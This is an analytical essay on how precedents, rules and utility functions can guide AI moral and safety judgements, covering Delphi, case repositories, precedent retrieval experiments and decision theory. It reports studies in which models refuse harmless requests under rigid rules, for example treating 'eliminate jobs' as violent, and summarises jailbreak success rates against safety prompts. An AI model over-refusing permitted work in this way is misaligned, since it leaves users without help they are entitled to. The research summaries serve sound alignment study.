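A language model can judge a case as well as describe it, and its designers can use settled cases to influence its verdict in three ways. They can train the model on the cases, which changes its weights so that it later answers without looking anything up. They can store the cases and add the most similar ones to the prompt when a question arrives. Or they can write rules and attach cases that show what the rules mean.

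If designers trained a model on the medication example, it might answer "respect" for X, but nobody could easily tell whether C or D had influenced the answer. With retrieval, a reviewer could at least see that the model had received C and D. With illustrated rules, C might appear as an example under "respect an informed refusal", and the model would have to work out how far the rule applies beyond C.

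### Delphi: training on 1.7 million judgements

The best-known model trained on moral cases is Delphi, which the Allen Institute for AI opened to the public in October 2021. *Investigating machine moral judgement through the Delphi experiment* (Jiang, Hwang and colleagues, 2025, *Nature Machine Intelligence*) gives the fullest account of it. Delphi gives moral verdicts itself, unlike the reward models that companies use to score a chatbot's answers. A user types in a situation, and Delphi classifies it as good, bad or a matter of personal discretion and adds a short comment such as "it's rude".

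Delphi's training data, the Commonsense Norm Bank, contains 1.7 million judgements of everyday situations. Jiang and colleagues combined four existing datasets, whose contributors were mainly educated white Americans paid to do small online tasks. They also used templates to reword many entries, for example by reversing a judgement and marking the reversed version as wrong, so the data contains fewer than 1.7 million separate human judgements. The underlying language model had already learned to answer common-sense questions. It needed that knowledge because judging whether a child may touch an electric socket with a coin, for example, requires knowing what would happen.

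The idea comes from a procedure John Rawls proposed in 1951. A philosopher would show many people a variety of moral situations and look for patterns in their verdicts. Jiang and colleagues preferred this to writing rules partly because it leaves less room for researchers' own values. They admit it doesn't remove those values entirely, since somebody still has to choose the data.

Delphi handles changes of context fairly well. It labels killing a bear as wrong, killing a bear to save a child as okay, and killing a bear to please a child as wrong. On examples outside its training data, its verdicts matched the crowdworkers' 92.8% of the time. GPT-4 scored 79.5% and GPT-3 scored 60.2%.

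The comparison is slightly biased in Delphi's favor. GPT-3's score rose to 82.8% when its prompt included 30 examples, so much of its original deficit probably came from a lack of information about how the Norm Bank's contributors tended to answer. GPT-4 was tested without examples. It is also an old model now, so the result is weak evidence about current ones.

Delphi also needed surprisingly few cases to do well. With 0.1% of the training data, or at most about 1,700 examples, it reached 86.9% accuracy. The full set, with a thousand times as many cases, raised accuracy on the same test to 93.2%, roughly halving the errors. Most of the ability seems to have come from the language model's earlier training, and it learned from the first few cases which verdicts people wanted.

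### What Delphi got wrong

Visitors to the public website quickly found bad answers. Carnegie Council's *Money Can't Buy You Morality* gives the example of spending on Christmas presents for one's own children. Delphi's answers rated $15 as reasonable and both $15,000 and $15 million as okay, and only $15 billion got a negative answer. Other visitors got racist, sexist and pro-genocidal answers. A disclaimer appeared on the website within days.

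Jiang and colleagues later tested Delphi for bias more systematically, combining 38 statements of human rights with 213 descriptions of people to make 8,094 sentences such as "poor people have the right to own property". Delphi's answers contradicted 1.3% of them. The rate was about 6% for descriptions of economic status (such as poor or homeless people) and zero for descriptions of gender and sexual orientation. When the researchers changed "have the right" to "should have the right", the overall rate fell to 0.2%. Some of the original errors may therefore have been claims about how the world treats poor people, though that would probably not reassure a user who asked about their rights.

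Delphi's judgments about manners also largely reflected American norms. It correctly labeled kissing someone on the cheek in greeting as normal in France and rude in Vietnam, but it labeled eating with the left hand as normal in India, where many people find it offensive.

The researchers tried two repairs. For the first, they asked crowdworkers to correct Delphi's answers to about 78,000 questions from the public website, many about race or gender, and added the corrections to the training data for a new version. Disagreement with the human-rights sentences fell from 1.3% to 0.7%. A case-based system ought to improve in this way, by adding settled cases where it goes wrong.

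For the second repair, they added rules. The hybrid system breaks a situation into parts and gets Delphi's verdict on each part and on several rewordings. It adds verdicts from ten moral rules, such as "do not kill", based on the work of the philosopher Bernard Gert. A program then looks for the overall verdict that leaves the fewest contradictions. The system was meant for questions that people rarely get wrong, such as whether genocide is acceptable if it creates jobs. Accuracy rose by 3.7% on morally charged questions designed to trip Delphi up, and fell by 2.0% on the Norm Bank.

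The hybrid's score on the Norm Bank fell, but its verdicts weren't necessarily worse. The score measures agreement with the crowdworkers, so a rule that corrects a prejudice they share will lower it. Jiang and colleagues don't present Delphi as an authority on how people should live. In terms of Rawls's later method, reflective equilibrium, they had built mainly the half that starts from verdicts on cases.

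### How to build a case repository

Feng, Chen and colleagues (2023) at the University of Washington, with funding from OpenAI, took more care over where their cases came from. *Case Repositories* describes a procedure for building a public collection of cases to guide AI systems, which they tried on requests for legal advice.

They started with 33 seed cases, taken from the Reddit forum r/legaladvice and from existing legal cases. In one, the owner of a popular mobile game sells players' data and wants to know what a legal strategy should cover. In another, a guest has refused to leave a flat and hit his host.

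Each case concerns how an AI system should respond to the person asking. The team offered five types of response: a warning that the request breaks the content policy, a refusal with advice to see a professional, a general answer, a specific answer that cites relevant laws, and a follow-up question.

Next, 20 legal experts discussed the seed cases in six online workshops in August 2023. They said which responses they would accept and which factors their decision depended on. For the mobile game, they named five factors, including whether any players are children, where the company operates and whether its advertisers also collect data.

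GPT-4 then wrote new versions of each case by changing one dimension at a time. For the advertisers, it wrote one version in which they collect no data, one in which they collect data but keep it to themselves, and one in which they share it with the company. The researchers can ask for more versions if they want smaller steps between them.

Finally, members of the public rate how appropriate each type of response to each case is, how likely it is to harm them, and how likely it is to harm others who ask the same question. They can also edit the new cases, which helps because some combinations of case and dimension make no sense.

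This procedure would suit the medication example, where clinicians might say that their verdict on X depends on whether the harm is reversible. A language model could write three versions of X, in which the patient recovers within a day, recovers in a month, or suffers permanent damage. If the public chose "respect" for the first two and "notify" for the third, the designer would learn that reversibility, which the two scores leave out, affects the verdict, and that the verdict changes somewhere between a month-long recovery and permanent damage.

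Covering more variations soon requires many more cases, though. With five dimensions and three versions of each, changing one dimension at a time gives 15 new cases per seed case, or 495 for 33 seeds. Covering every combination would take 243 cases per seed, or 8,019 in all, and the public would have to rate five responses to each case. Feng and colleagues hadn't yet decided how to tell when a repository has enough cases and ratings.

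### Caputo's comparison with judges

Caputo treats this project as one side of an old argument about how judges should decide cases. In this comparison, training data plays the role of precedent. Anthropic's Constitutional AI, which trains a model to evaluate answers by a list of written principles, resembles Ronald Dworkin's legal philosophy, in which judges interpret the law in light of moral principles. A case repository resembles Sunstein's account of law as reasoning by analogy.

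It is hard to make a language model predictable with either principles or cases. A principle such as "do what is good for humanity" has to be interpreted using the model's training data, in which some cultures and periods have more influence than others. Cases make the meaning more specific, but the model still has to infer which of their features mattered. A boy in an example of Hart's has the same problem when he sees his father take off his hat in church and has to work out which parts of the behavior to copy.

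Caputo also objects to letting experts choose the dimensions along which the cases vary. The project aims to represent many points of view, but people outside the workshops have no say in this choice. In Caputo's alternative, members of the public first choose principles, such as fairness. A language model then generates possible applications of each principle, and the public judges whether they fit it. If people who started from different principles accept the same verdict, the case becomes a fixed point for the model. Caputo wants the public to be able to correct how a model extends its cases, just as Congress can pass a law to overturn a court's decision.

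This would make the process more democratic, but it wouldn't leave the choice of dimensions entirely to the public, because the language model would now select which applications people see. Its selections are harder to question than those of 20 lawyers. Members of the public may also miss things that experts would notice, such as the extra legal duties a game company has if children play its game.

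Caputo wrote in the 2025 journal article that nobody had yet used the repository to train or align a model. The version Caputo posted in May 2026 repeats this, but the statement dates from spring 2024, and Caputo has since begun working with the team. The University of Washington project page still lists two tasks as future work: choosing which cases to retrieve for a new question, and turning the old judgements into a response. Nothing published indicates that a model has since learned from the repository.

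### Retrieving precedents when a question arrives

Two members of the Washington team, Quan Ze Chen and Amy Zhang, have tested precedents without training a model on them. In their method, case law grounding, a person or a language model decides a new case after looking at similar past decisions. *How Retrieved Past Cases Influence LLM Approval Decisions* (Yao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports that precedents brought decisions closer to the correct answers than high-level rules did in most of the communities Chen and Zhang studied.

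A designer can also train a model on a store of cases and retrieve from it. *Customize Multi-modal RAI Guardrails with Precedent-based predictions* (2025) describes a system that does this to check images against a safety policy. The designers train the model on the precedents, then retrieve the most relevant ones for each new image by comparing embeddings of the images or their captions. They retrieve only a few because the whole collection wouldn't fit in the prompt.

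Neither result shows how a model uses a precedent. A retrieved case contains facts and a verdict, and Yao and colleagues tested the effect of each separately. They paraphrased nine public policies on refunds, warranties and similar claims, and wrote 65 requests that DeepSeek V4.1 Flash sometimes approved and sometimes denied. The requests aren't moral dilemmas, but they have the same structure as X because each is a new case that the written policy doesn't clearly settle.

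In one request, a guest wants a refund because the hot water in a rented flat runs out after ten minutes. Without precedents, DeepSeek approved the refund in three of six attempts. The researchers then showed it three nearly identical cases with weaker claims, such as one in which the guests had left the tap running for an hour. DeepSeek denied the new claim in all six attempts when the record showed that the company had denied the earlier claims, and approved it in all six when the researchers changed only the recorded decisions to approvals.

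They repeated this for all 65 requests, and then with six models from Anthropic and OpenAI. The table shows the change in the approval rate, in percentage points. Asterisks mark changes too small to distinguish from zero.

| Model | Recorded verdicts changed from "deny" to "approve" | No verdicts shown, facts changed from weak claims to strong ones |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | +39.1 | −23.8 |
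| Claude Haiku 5.5 | +28.2 | −22.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | +11.0 | −27.2 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | −4.4* | −19.0 |
| GPT-6 Luna | +23.3 | −19.5 |
| GPT-6.1 Terra | +3.8* | −12.8 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | −3.1* | −27.2 |

Four of the seven models followed the recorded verdicts, and the largest model from each company did not. Telling DeepSeek not to rely on past decisions reduced the effect from 39.0 points to 29.1 in a separate run. When the precedents were variants of a different request under the same policy, the effect on DeepSeek fell to 6.3 points, which the researchers couldn't distinguish from zero. DeepSeek therefore behaved rather like a nearest-case method, giving much more weight to close matches.

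More surprisingly, the last column shows that when the precedents had no verdicts, strong claims in them made every model less likely to approve the new claim. Ten minutes of hot water looked like a minor inconvenience next to the case of a guest who had no running water. In the medication example, a model given D without its verdict might rate X's harm of 6 as modest compared with 9, and so respect the refusal. Neither the nearest-case method nor the result model of precedent works like this, because in both, a case without a verdict can't influence a new decision.

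Yao and colleagues suggest two explanations. The model may detect what the new request lacks and treat the difference as important, or the strong claims may raise the model's standard for approval. Their data don't show which is correct. The first is closer to how a lawyer distinguishes a case, but the model has no recorded verdict to distinguish.

Accurate precedents could even make a good model worse. Three people used the written policies to judge 40 of the requests and agreed on an answer to each. Without precedents, GPT-6.1 Sol matched the clear "approve" and "deny" answers 94.9% of the time. When a keyword search supplied similar cases with correct verdicts, Sol's agreement fell by 15.4 percentage points and Claude Opus 5.5's fell by 19.7. The researchers had chosen requests that were difficult for DeepSeek, and the human answers were judgement calls. Even so, a designer can't assume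 that adding correct precedents to a prompt will improve the verdicts, and should test this again whenever the model changes.

### Cases attached to written rules

OpenAI's Model Spec, a set of rules for its models first published in May 2024, illustrates many of the rules with sample requests, each with a better and a worse reply. Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, relies more on explained reasons and the model's good judgement, and keeps fixed rules for a few extreme harms. In both documents, the examples help to interpret the text, but no procedure makes the model follow the closest example.

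Caputo similarly recommends attaching judged cases from many cultures to each principle in Constitutional AI. Some of these cases should involve conflicts between principles, so that the model can learn which ones people put first.

Jin, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning over Precedents Alongside Statutes*, tested whether cases work better than detailed rules. They started from deliberative alignment, an OpenAI method that trains a model to reason about written safety rules before it answers. They worried that a model might apply such rules too rigidly. For example, a teacher might ask for help with an exercise in which students attack a simple website they host themselves. A model with the rule "refuse all cyberattack generation" would probably refuse, even though the decision should depend on whether anyone could use the code against a real system.

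### Rules and cases in the prompt

In their first experiment, Jin and colleagues put either a long set of safety rules or a few simple rules with illustrative cases into the prompt, without training the models. They then sent the models harmful requests, both plainly worded and disguised by two published attack methods. The attack success rate is the percentage of harmful requests the model complies with.

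The first attack succeeded against the smaller of two LLaMA models 44.4% of the time with no added prompt, 78.3% with the long rules and 72.2% with the cases. Against the larger model, the rates were 33.6%, 58.5% and 55.2%. The second attack also succeeded more often against the smaller model when either prompt was added. Against the larger model, it succeeded more often with the rules, but about as often with the cases (38.8%) as with no prompt (39.3%).

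Both prompts did help a third model, Deepthought-8B, which was built to reason before answering. The first attack's success rate fell from 84.0% to 55.8% with the rules and 48.4% with the cases. If a model hasn't been trained to reason about safety, its reasoning may lead it to comply.

In all three models, the cases worked better than the long rules against both attacks. The long rules also made all three refuse harmless requests more often. One such request was about how to eliminate jobs at a company, and a model checking for violations can treat "eliminate" as violent.

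### Training on 500 examples

In the second experiment, Jin and colleagues trained the smaller LLaMA model and Deepthought on 500 harmful requests. One version of each model learned to give the same brief refusal every time. Another learned from answers containing reasoning about detailed rules, and a third from answers containing reasoning about simple rules with cases. The researchers then used the case-based prompts in another method, case-augmented deliberative alignment (CADA). The table shows the success rates of both attacks.

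| Training | LLaMA-3-8B, first attack | LLaMA-3-8B, second attack | Deepthought-8B, first attack | Deepthought-8B, second attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 44.4% | 19.4% | 84.0% | 48.7% |
| Brief refusals | 37.1% | 9.0% | 51.4% | 6.1% |
| Detailed rules | 38.0% | 15.0% | 79.9% | 39.7% |
| Simple rules with cases | 30.5% | 12.2% | 78.6% | 31.1% |
| CADA | 20.4% | 8.1% | 76.2% | 23.0% |

Training with cases beat training with detailed rules in all four columns, but against the first attack the gap was 7.5 points on LLaMA and only 1.3 on Deepthought, where the result for cases varied by about a point between runs. Training on brief refusals did better than training with cases in three of the four columns.

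A model trained on brief refusals can learn to refuse harmless requests too. Jin and colleagues checked for this with XSTest, a set of safe requests that sound dangerous. Before this training, LLaMA answered 88.0% of them and Deepthought 88.8%. Training with cases reduced these figures slightly, to 85.2% and 86.6%, while training on brief refusals reduced them much more.

CADA was meant to remove that remaining loss. The model writes its own reasoning about each harmful request, using the simple rules and cases, and gets a reward *r* for the result:

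$$r=\begin{cases}-1 & \text{if it complies}\\ 0 & \text{if it refuses without reasoning}\\ 1 & \text{if it refuses after reasoning}\end{cases}$$

Training makes highly rewarded answers more likely, and a penalty keeps the model from moving too far from its original behaviour. Afterwards, LLaMA answered 89.1% of the safe requests and Deepthought answered 91.2%, both slightly more than before any training. Their scores on tests of mathematics and general knowledge hardly changed. On two further sets of harmful requests, CADA had the lowest attack success rates of the methods Jin and colleagues compared.

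These are good results for so few examples. But the reward only checks whether the model gives reasoning, not whether the reasoning is good. Jin and colleagues say that the reasons models gave for refusing were generally sensible. The training set also contained only harmful requests, so the model was never rewarded for recognising a harmless one. Its willingness to answer safe requests may come as much from the penalty for changing as from the cases.

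### What the comparison leaves untested

In Jin and colleagues' experiment, the models that saw cases also had shorter and simpler rules. No model had the simple rules alone, so some or all of the improvement could have come from removing the long rules. No model had cases without rules either, so the experiment can't show that cases could replace rules.

The evidence for the final method, CADA, has a similar gap. Jin and colleagues compared CADA with other ways of training on the case-based answers, but not with the same reward-based training on detailed rules. CADA's 20.4% on LLaMA looks far better than the 38.0% for rules, but the two results differ in training method as well as material. Brief refusals were also much safer than CADA on Deepthought, at 51.4% and 6.1% against 76.2% and 23.0%.

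Here the model read or wrote reasoning that included cases and then produced its own answer. Unlike in the medication example, it didn't use a formula to measure how close a new request was to each case, or take its verdict from the nearest one. The results support giving models examples along with rules, but they don't test any of the similarity measures that gave different answers for X.

### Turning examples back into a rule

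Another experiment found written rules more useful than bare examples. In *Self-Guided Adaptive Safety Alignment*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2025) tested three sizes of the model Qwen3 on two collections of disguised requests, some harmful and some harmless. They averaged the proportion of harmful requests that the model handled safely and the proportion of harmless ones that it didn't refuse, so a perfect score is 1.

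They compared prompts containing sample requests and answers with a prompt based on OpenAI's usage policies. The policy prompt scored higher in five of the six combinations of model and collection, even against the better of two sets of examples. With the largest model and the first collection, the policy prompt scored 0.928 and the examples scored 0.845. This doesn't contradict Jin and colleagues, who gave their models cases and simple rules together.

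Wang and colleagues then had each model write its own guideline. The model read a few harmful and harmless requests, described what separated them, and tested that description on more requests. It revised the guideline four times in response to its mistakes and kept the version it rated best. Brewer's judge and MedEthEx make much the same use of cases.

On the two larger models, these guidelines beat both the examples and the policy every time. On the middle-sized model, the guidelines scored 0.960 and 0.967 on the two collections, while the policy scored 0.896 and 0.833. Another practical advantage is that a person can read and correct the guidelines before anyone relies on them.

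On the smallest model, the guideline did worse than the policy. The model had written a rule to respond as usual to clearly fictional requests, although harmful requests are often disguised as fiction. When the researchers gave it the middle-sized model's guideline instead, its score on the first collection rose from 0.776 to 0.928, so it could apply a good rule even though it couldn't work one out from the examples.

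## Whether case-based judgment avoids utility functions

A case-based machine can choose exactly as if it were maximising a utility function, even though designers often turn to cases to avoid writing one. In the medication example, suppose we score each verdict by the negative of the distance from X to the closest settled case with that verdict. "Respect" then scores −2.83 and "notify" −3.16, and the nearest-case method picks "respect", the higher score.

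This proves little, because the same method works for any single choice. Whatever the assistant does about X, someone can assign that act a 1 and the other a 0. Utility functions are more interesting when one set of numbers has to fit many choices, including those with uncertain results.

### What the representation theorem requires

In 1944 John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern worked out when a utility function can represent a person's preferences over lotteries, which are options that lead to different outcomes with known probabilities. A utility function represents these preferences if the person always prefers the lottery with the higher expected utility. By their theorem, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* sets out, such a function exists if and only if the preferences meet four conditions.

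| Condition | What it requires |
|---|---|
| Completeness | Given any two options, the person prefers one or is indifferent between them |
| Transitivity | If B is at least as good as A, and C at least as good as B, then C is at least as good as A |
| Continuity | If B ranks between A and C, some lottery between A and C is exactly as good as B |
| Independence | Mixing two options with the same chance of a third doesn't change which is better |

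Continuity also lets us measure utilities. Suppose the assistant's reviewers give a utility of 1 to a patient staying well without her tablets and 0 to her becoming seriously ill. They then consider a third outcome, in which a clinician pressures her into taking the tablets. If they think this is exactly as good as a lottery with a 0.8 chance of her staying well without the tablets and a 0.2 chance of her becoming seriously ill, its utility is 0.8.

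The reviewers needn't have these numbers in their heads or calculate anything. A case-based judge whose preferences met all four conditions would therefore count as a utility maximiser, even if it only looked up cases.

People often violate independence. In a problem from the economist Maurice Allais, many people prefer a certain $2,400 to a lottery with a 33% chance of $2,500, a 66% chance of $2,400 and a 1% chance of nothing. But many of them also prefer a 33% chance of $2,500 to a 34% chance of $2,400. If getting nothing has a utility of 0, the first preference implies that 0.34 × u($2,400) is greater than 0.33 × u($2,500), and the second implies the opposite. No utility function over these amounts of money could reproduce a case base that contained both verdicts.

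A case-based judge could also violate transitivity if a different feature stood out in each comparison. The Stanford Encyclopedia gives the example of three cars, where speed matters most in comparing the first and second, safety in comparing the second and third, and beauty in comparing the first and third. Someone with circular preferences might pay for each swap from one car to the next and end up with the original car and less money.

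### Lexical priorities

Under lexical priority, one consideration always comes first and another only breaks ties. Suppose a clinic wants the assistant to rank refusals by harm, and to consider understanding only when two patients have the same harm score. If all scores are whole numbers from 0 to 10, the formula 11 × harm − understanding gives this ranking, because one point of harm outweighs the largest possible difference in understanding. Numbers can represent any complete and transitive ranking of a finite set of options.

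The difficulty arises when harm is uncertain. A 1% chance of one extra point of harm adds only 0.11 to the expected score, which is less than one point of understanding. The assistant would therefore sometimes let understanding outweigh a small risk of harm. A larger multiplier only lowers the risk at which this happens. If the clinic would never accept such a trade, however small the risk, its preferences violate continuity.

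Few people can live by such a strict priority, though. Many say they wouldn't accept any chance of death for $10, but would cross a road to pick up a $10 note they had dropped. Almost every refusal of medicine carries a tiny risk of serious harm, so an assistant that always put avoiding such harm first would call a clinician about nearly all of them.

### Options on a par

Whether completeness is a harmless assumption for a machine depends on what a preference is. If preferring an act just means choosing it, the assistant's preferences are automatically complete, because it has to do something about X. But most philosophers take a preference to be a judgement that one option is better, and people may not have such a judgement about every pair of options. For example, it isn't obvious how to compare teaching two more people to read with enabling two more people to reach the age of sixty.

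Ruth Chang argues that some options are neither better than, worse than, nor equal to each other, but "on a par". *The possibility of parity* (Chang, 2002) compares careers in accounting and skydiving. Suppose neither career seems better to someone. If the two were equally good, a slightly higher salary for the accountant should make accounting better, but it may not. *Parity of Value* (2007) makes the same argument about artists. A slightly improved Mozart would be a greater creative genius than the real one, but still not greater than Michelangelo, so the real Mozart and Michelangelo can't have been equally great.

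A single utility scale can't represent this. Chang (2005) points out in *Parity, Interval Value, and Choice* that one real number can only be greater than, less than or equal to another.

Chang also argues that options on a par are comparable. Michelangelo is clearly better than Talentlessi, an imaginary and very bad composer. If we improve Talentlessi in tiny steps until he is as good as Mozart, no single step seems large enough to make him and Michelangelo incomparable. Elson (2014), in *Heaps and Chains*, objects that this argument depends on the vagueness of "comparable", just as the argument that removing one grain of sand at a time never destroys a heap depends on the vagueness of "heap". The dispute matters for practical reasoning because Chang thinks people can justify a choice between comparable options but perhaps not between incomparable ones. Whether such options are on a par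 or incomparable, giving each a single number doesn't fully capture how they relate.

The result model of precedent has similar gaps. It leaves X open even if we raise the harm score from 6 to 6.5, or to 10. Leaving X open therefore doesn't mean that notifying and respecting are equally good, because if they were, a little more harm should be enough to favour notifying.

An open verdict may mean that the two acts are on a par, or only that nobody has judged a similar enough case, and the designer can't tell which. When understanding is 7, for example, the four settled cases leave the verdict open at every level of harm because there are so few of them.

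### Brown's limits on rewriting moral theories

Philosophers sometimes try to "consequentialise" a theory that doesn't seem to be about outcomes. If the theory forbids breaking promises, they count a broken promise as a bad part of the outcome and recommend the act with the best outcome. If this worked for every theory, it would work for any set of case-based verdicts too.

Brown (2011), in *Consequentialize This*, proves that it doesn't. Brown treats an act's outcome as the whole world that would result from it, and asks when a single complete ranking of worlds can identify the right acts in every choice. The theory has to meet three conditions:

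- Different people choosing between the same worlds have the same right options.
- Every choice includes at least one right option.
- If *x* is right and *y* is wrong in one choice, *y* isn't right in any other choice that includes *x*.

Common moral views violate each of these conditions. Suppose an assistant must not break a patient's confidence even to stop two other assistants from breaking their patients' confidence. The three assistants may then have to prefer different worlds, which violates the first condition. Reviewers would violate the second if they decided that some refusal was a true dilemma, in which both notifying and respecting were wrong. A utility maximiser can't face such a dilemma, because any finite list of options includes at least one with the highest utility.

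Brown illustrates the third with a theory on which an act is right if it produces at least 80% of the well-being that the best available act would. If the options produce 120, 100 and 80 units, the 100-unit option is right and the 80-unit option is wrong. If we replace the 120-unit option with one that produces 60, the 80-unit option becomes right even though the 100-unit option is still available, so no fixed ranking gives both results.

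One reply to Brown, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Consequentializing* attributes to James Dreier, is that theories with true dilemmas are implausible, so being unable to represent them is no great loss. Peterson has suggested ranking the options in a circle, so that each one is worse than another. That might preserve the idea of ranking outcomes, but it doesn't provide a utility function, because numbers can't keep rising all the way around a circle.

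Another reply is to give each agent its own ranking. Brown objects that there is then no single good that everyone ought to maximise. This is a fair objection to a theory of morality, but it isn't a problem for an engineer, who can give each assistant its own utility function.

Even if a utility function matched every verdict, it might not explain them. E. F. Carritt and W. D. Ross argued that if broken promises are bad, it is because breaking a promise is wrong, not the other way round. Similarly, a utility function could match the verdict in case C without recording that the reviewers respected the refusal because the patient understood it. This matters if the assistant has to explain itself to the patient's family.

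### What the designer still has to specify

Peterson recommends the geometric method partly because nobody has to specify a utility function beforehand. Peterson leaves open whether some utility function could match the method, and considers the question irrelevant to this practical advantage.

This advantage is smaller than it sounds. In the medication example, the utility designer chose one number, the weight on understanding. The nearest-case designer supplied eight scores and four verdicts, then chose a similarity weight, a scale and a distance formula. The comparison is a little unfair, since the utility designer also looked at the four cases. But the nearest-case designer still has to specify the similarity weights and verdicts correctly.

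The similarity weight is no easier to choose than the utility weight. With both methods, the settled cases are consistent with either verdict on X, but only changing the utility weight reliably moves the verdict in the direction the designer intends.

Instead of choosing a weight, Peterson's designer could ask people to compare whole cases, but the work grows quickly with the number of cases. A hundred cases make 4,950 pairs, and each pair needs ratings from many people.

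Still, Peterson is probably right that people find some of this information easier to provide. Most reviewers could say what the assistant should do when a confused man refuses his heart drug, but few could say how many points of harm should balance one point of understanding. But a designer who wants a utility function can get the same advantage by asking people about cases.

### Case-based decision theory

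The economists Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler developed a theory that keeps utilities but uses similar past cases in place of probabilities. In *Case-Based Decision Theory* (Gilboa and Schmeidler, 1995), each act's score is the sum of the utilities it produced in the past, weighted by how similar each past problem is to the present one:

$$U(a)=\sum_{(q,a,r)\in M}s(p,q)\,u(r)$$

Here $p$ is the present problem and $M$ is the decision maker's memory. Each remembered case consists of a problem $q$, the act $a$ that the decision maker chose and its result $r$. The function $s$ measures similarity and $u$ measures utility. These cases record what happened, whereas A to D record what reviewers thought the assistant should do.

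Suppose the home-care assistant remembers four earlier refusals, with these invented values:

| Similarity to X | Act | Result | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | notify | a nurse found a tablet that suited the patient | 4 |
| 0.5 | notify | the patient stopped trusting the assistant | −6 |
| 0.8 | respect | the patient stayed well | 3 |
| 0.2 | respect | the patient went to hospital | −8 |

Notifying scores 0.9 × 4 − 0.5 × 6 = 0.6, and respecting scores 0.8 × 3 − 0.2 × 8 = 0.8, so the assistant respects the refusal. It doesn't need to estimate the probability of a hospital visit or imagine results it has never seen. *Case-Based Decision Theory*, an earlier working paper by Gilboa and Schmeidler (1992), also emphasises that the theory doesn't start from probabilities or possible states of the world.

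But somebody still has to decide how bad it is for a patient to stop trusting the assistant, compared with going to hospital. The theory also requires the designer to choose a zero point, which expected utility theory doesn't. Zero represents the aspiration level, a result that is neither satisfying nor disappointing. If the designer raises the aspiration level by subtracting 2 from every utility, notifying scores −2.2 and respecting scores −1.2. In the original theory, an act the assistant has never tried, such as phoning the patient's daughter, scores zero and would now be chosen. In expected utility theory, subtracting 2 from every utility wouldn't change which act is chosen.

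The formula also adds past results instead of averaging them. An act that produced a utility of 1 in each of ten equally similar cases therefore scores higher than an act that produced 8 in one case.

*Case-Based Optimization* explains that a decision maker may keep choosing acts that meet the aspiration level without trying any others. Gilboa and Schmeidler have shown that a decision maker who faces the same problem repeatedly can eventually learn to make the best choices if the aspiration level adjusts suitably. A home-care assistant would need to be careful about learning this way, because it would be experimenting on patients.

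Giving every untried act a score of zero also seems wrong. In *Act similarity in case-based decision theory*, Gilboa and Schmeidler (1997) give the example of a woman considering buying a house in a neighbourhood where she once owned another. Her experience there should affect her choice, even though she has never bought this house. They therefore compare problem-act pairs, so that driving on the left in New York can resemble driving on the right in London. With this change, the assistant could judge a call to the daughter partly by how earlier calls to clinicians turned out.

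Case-based decision theory still excludes some of the moral views that expected utility excludes. *Utility in Case-Based Decision Theory* (Gilboa, Schmeidler and Wakker, 2002) derives both similarity and utility from a person's preferences, but it assumes that those preferences are complete and satisfy a version of continuity. One of its axioms rules out a lexical priority for honesty, such as that of a voter who would never support a candidate who had embezzled money, however many times the candidate had done well in other ways. To measure similarity and utility, researchers would also have to ask people what they would choose if past events had turned out differently, so the theory still relies on some imagined outcomes.

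### Fitting utilities to the settled cases

A designer can also use settled verdicts to find the utilities. In the medication example, suppose the assistant notifies a clinician when *a* × harm − *b* × understanding is positive, with positive weights *a* and *b*. Each settled case limits the ratio *b*/*a*, which is how much a point of understanding counts compared with a point of harm.

| Case | Verdict | What the score must satisfy | Limit on *b*/*a* |
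|---|---|---|---|
| A | notify | 8*a* − 2*b* > 0 | below 4 |
| B | respect | 2*a* − 8*b* ≤ 0 | at least 1/4 |
| C | respect | 4*a* − 9*b* ≤ 0 | at least 4/9 |
| D | notify | 9*a* − 6*b* > 0 | below 3/2 |

Together, these limits give the range found earlier, from 4/9 up to but not including 3/2. Cases A and B don't narrow it, because C and D set stricter limits. So the clearest cases, which a casuist would choose as paradigms, provide the least information about how to trade harm against understanding. The verdict on X still changes at 6/7.

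A single unusual case can greatly narrow the range of possible ratios. Adding case E, which has a harm of 10, an understanding of 8 and a verdict of "respect", raises the lower limit to 5/4. Every remaining ratio then gives "respect" for X, even though the reviewers' reason in E, that the patient was dying, is irrelevant to X. A utility function learned from cases can therefore have the same faults as the case base.

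The designer could also keep every ratio that fits and let the assistant act alone only when they all give the same verdict. With *a* set to 1, the score for X ranges from just above −4.5 to about 2.9, so the ratios give different verdicts and the assistant would ask for help. If X's harm score rose to 6.5, the case for notifying would be stronger under every ratio, but the ratios would still give different verdicts. This matches Chang's argument, in which a small improvement doesn't settle a hard comparison.

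In a related proposal, Joshua Gert represents each item's value as a range of numbers and counts one item as better only if its whole range is above the other's. Chang argues that this rule violates basic requirements of comparison. For example, if one vase has a range of 10 to 20 and a slightly more beautiful one has a range of 11 to 21, the rule can't count the second as better because the ranges overlap. A set of ratios avoids this problem because each ratio compares the two options separately.

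The set of ratios also settles more cases than the result model. For a patient with a harm score of 3 and an understanding score of 7, every ratio gives "respect", but the result model leaves the case open. The extra verdict depends on the assumption that a point of understanding is always worth the same amount of harm, which none of the reviewers stated.

### Reward models are utilities learned from cases

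AI companies fit utilities to human judgements on a much larger scale when they train chatbots. People compare two answers to the same request and choose the better one, and a separate program, the reward model, learns to give each answer a number. In the standard version, the probability that people prefer answer *y* to answer *z* depends on the gap between the two rewards:

$$P(y\succ z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(r(y)-r(z))}}$$

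Training adjusts the rewards until the predicted probabilities of the choices fit the recorded choices as well as possible. Each comparison is a small settled case, and the reward model generalises from these cases to new answers. The trained reward model is a utility function learned from cases rather than written by hand.

We can fit a tiny reward model to A to D by treating each verdict as a comparison between notifying and respecting. Suppose the gap in reward is again proportional to *a* × harm − *b* × understanding. For weights of a given overall size, the least certain of the four verdicts is as certain as possible when *a* and *b* are in the ratio 15 to 13. The score 15 × harm − 13 × understanding is then −57 for C and 57 for D, but only 90 − 91 = −1 for X. If the model assigns 99% probability to the verdicts on C and D, it assigns only about 52% to "respect" for X. An assistant that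 always chose the option with the higher reward would still respect the refusal, which would make this slight preference look like a firm decision.

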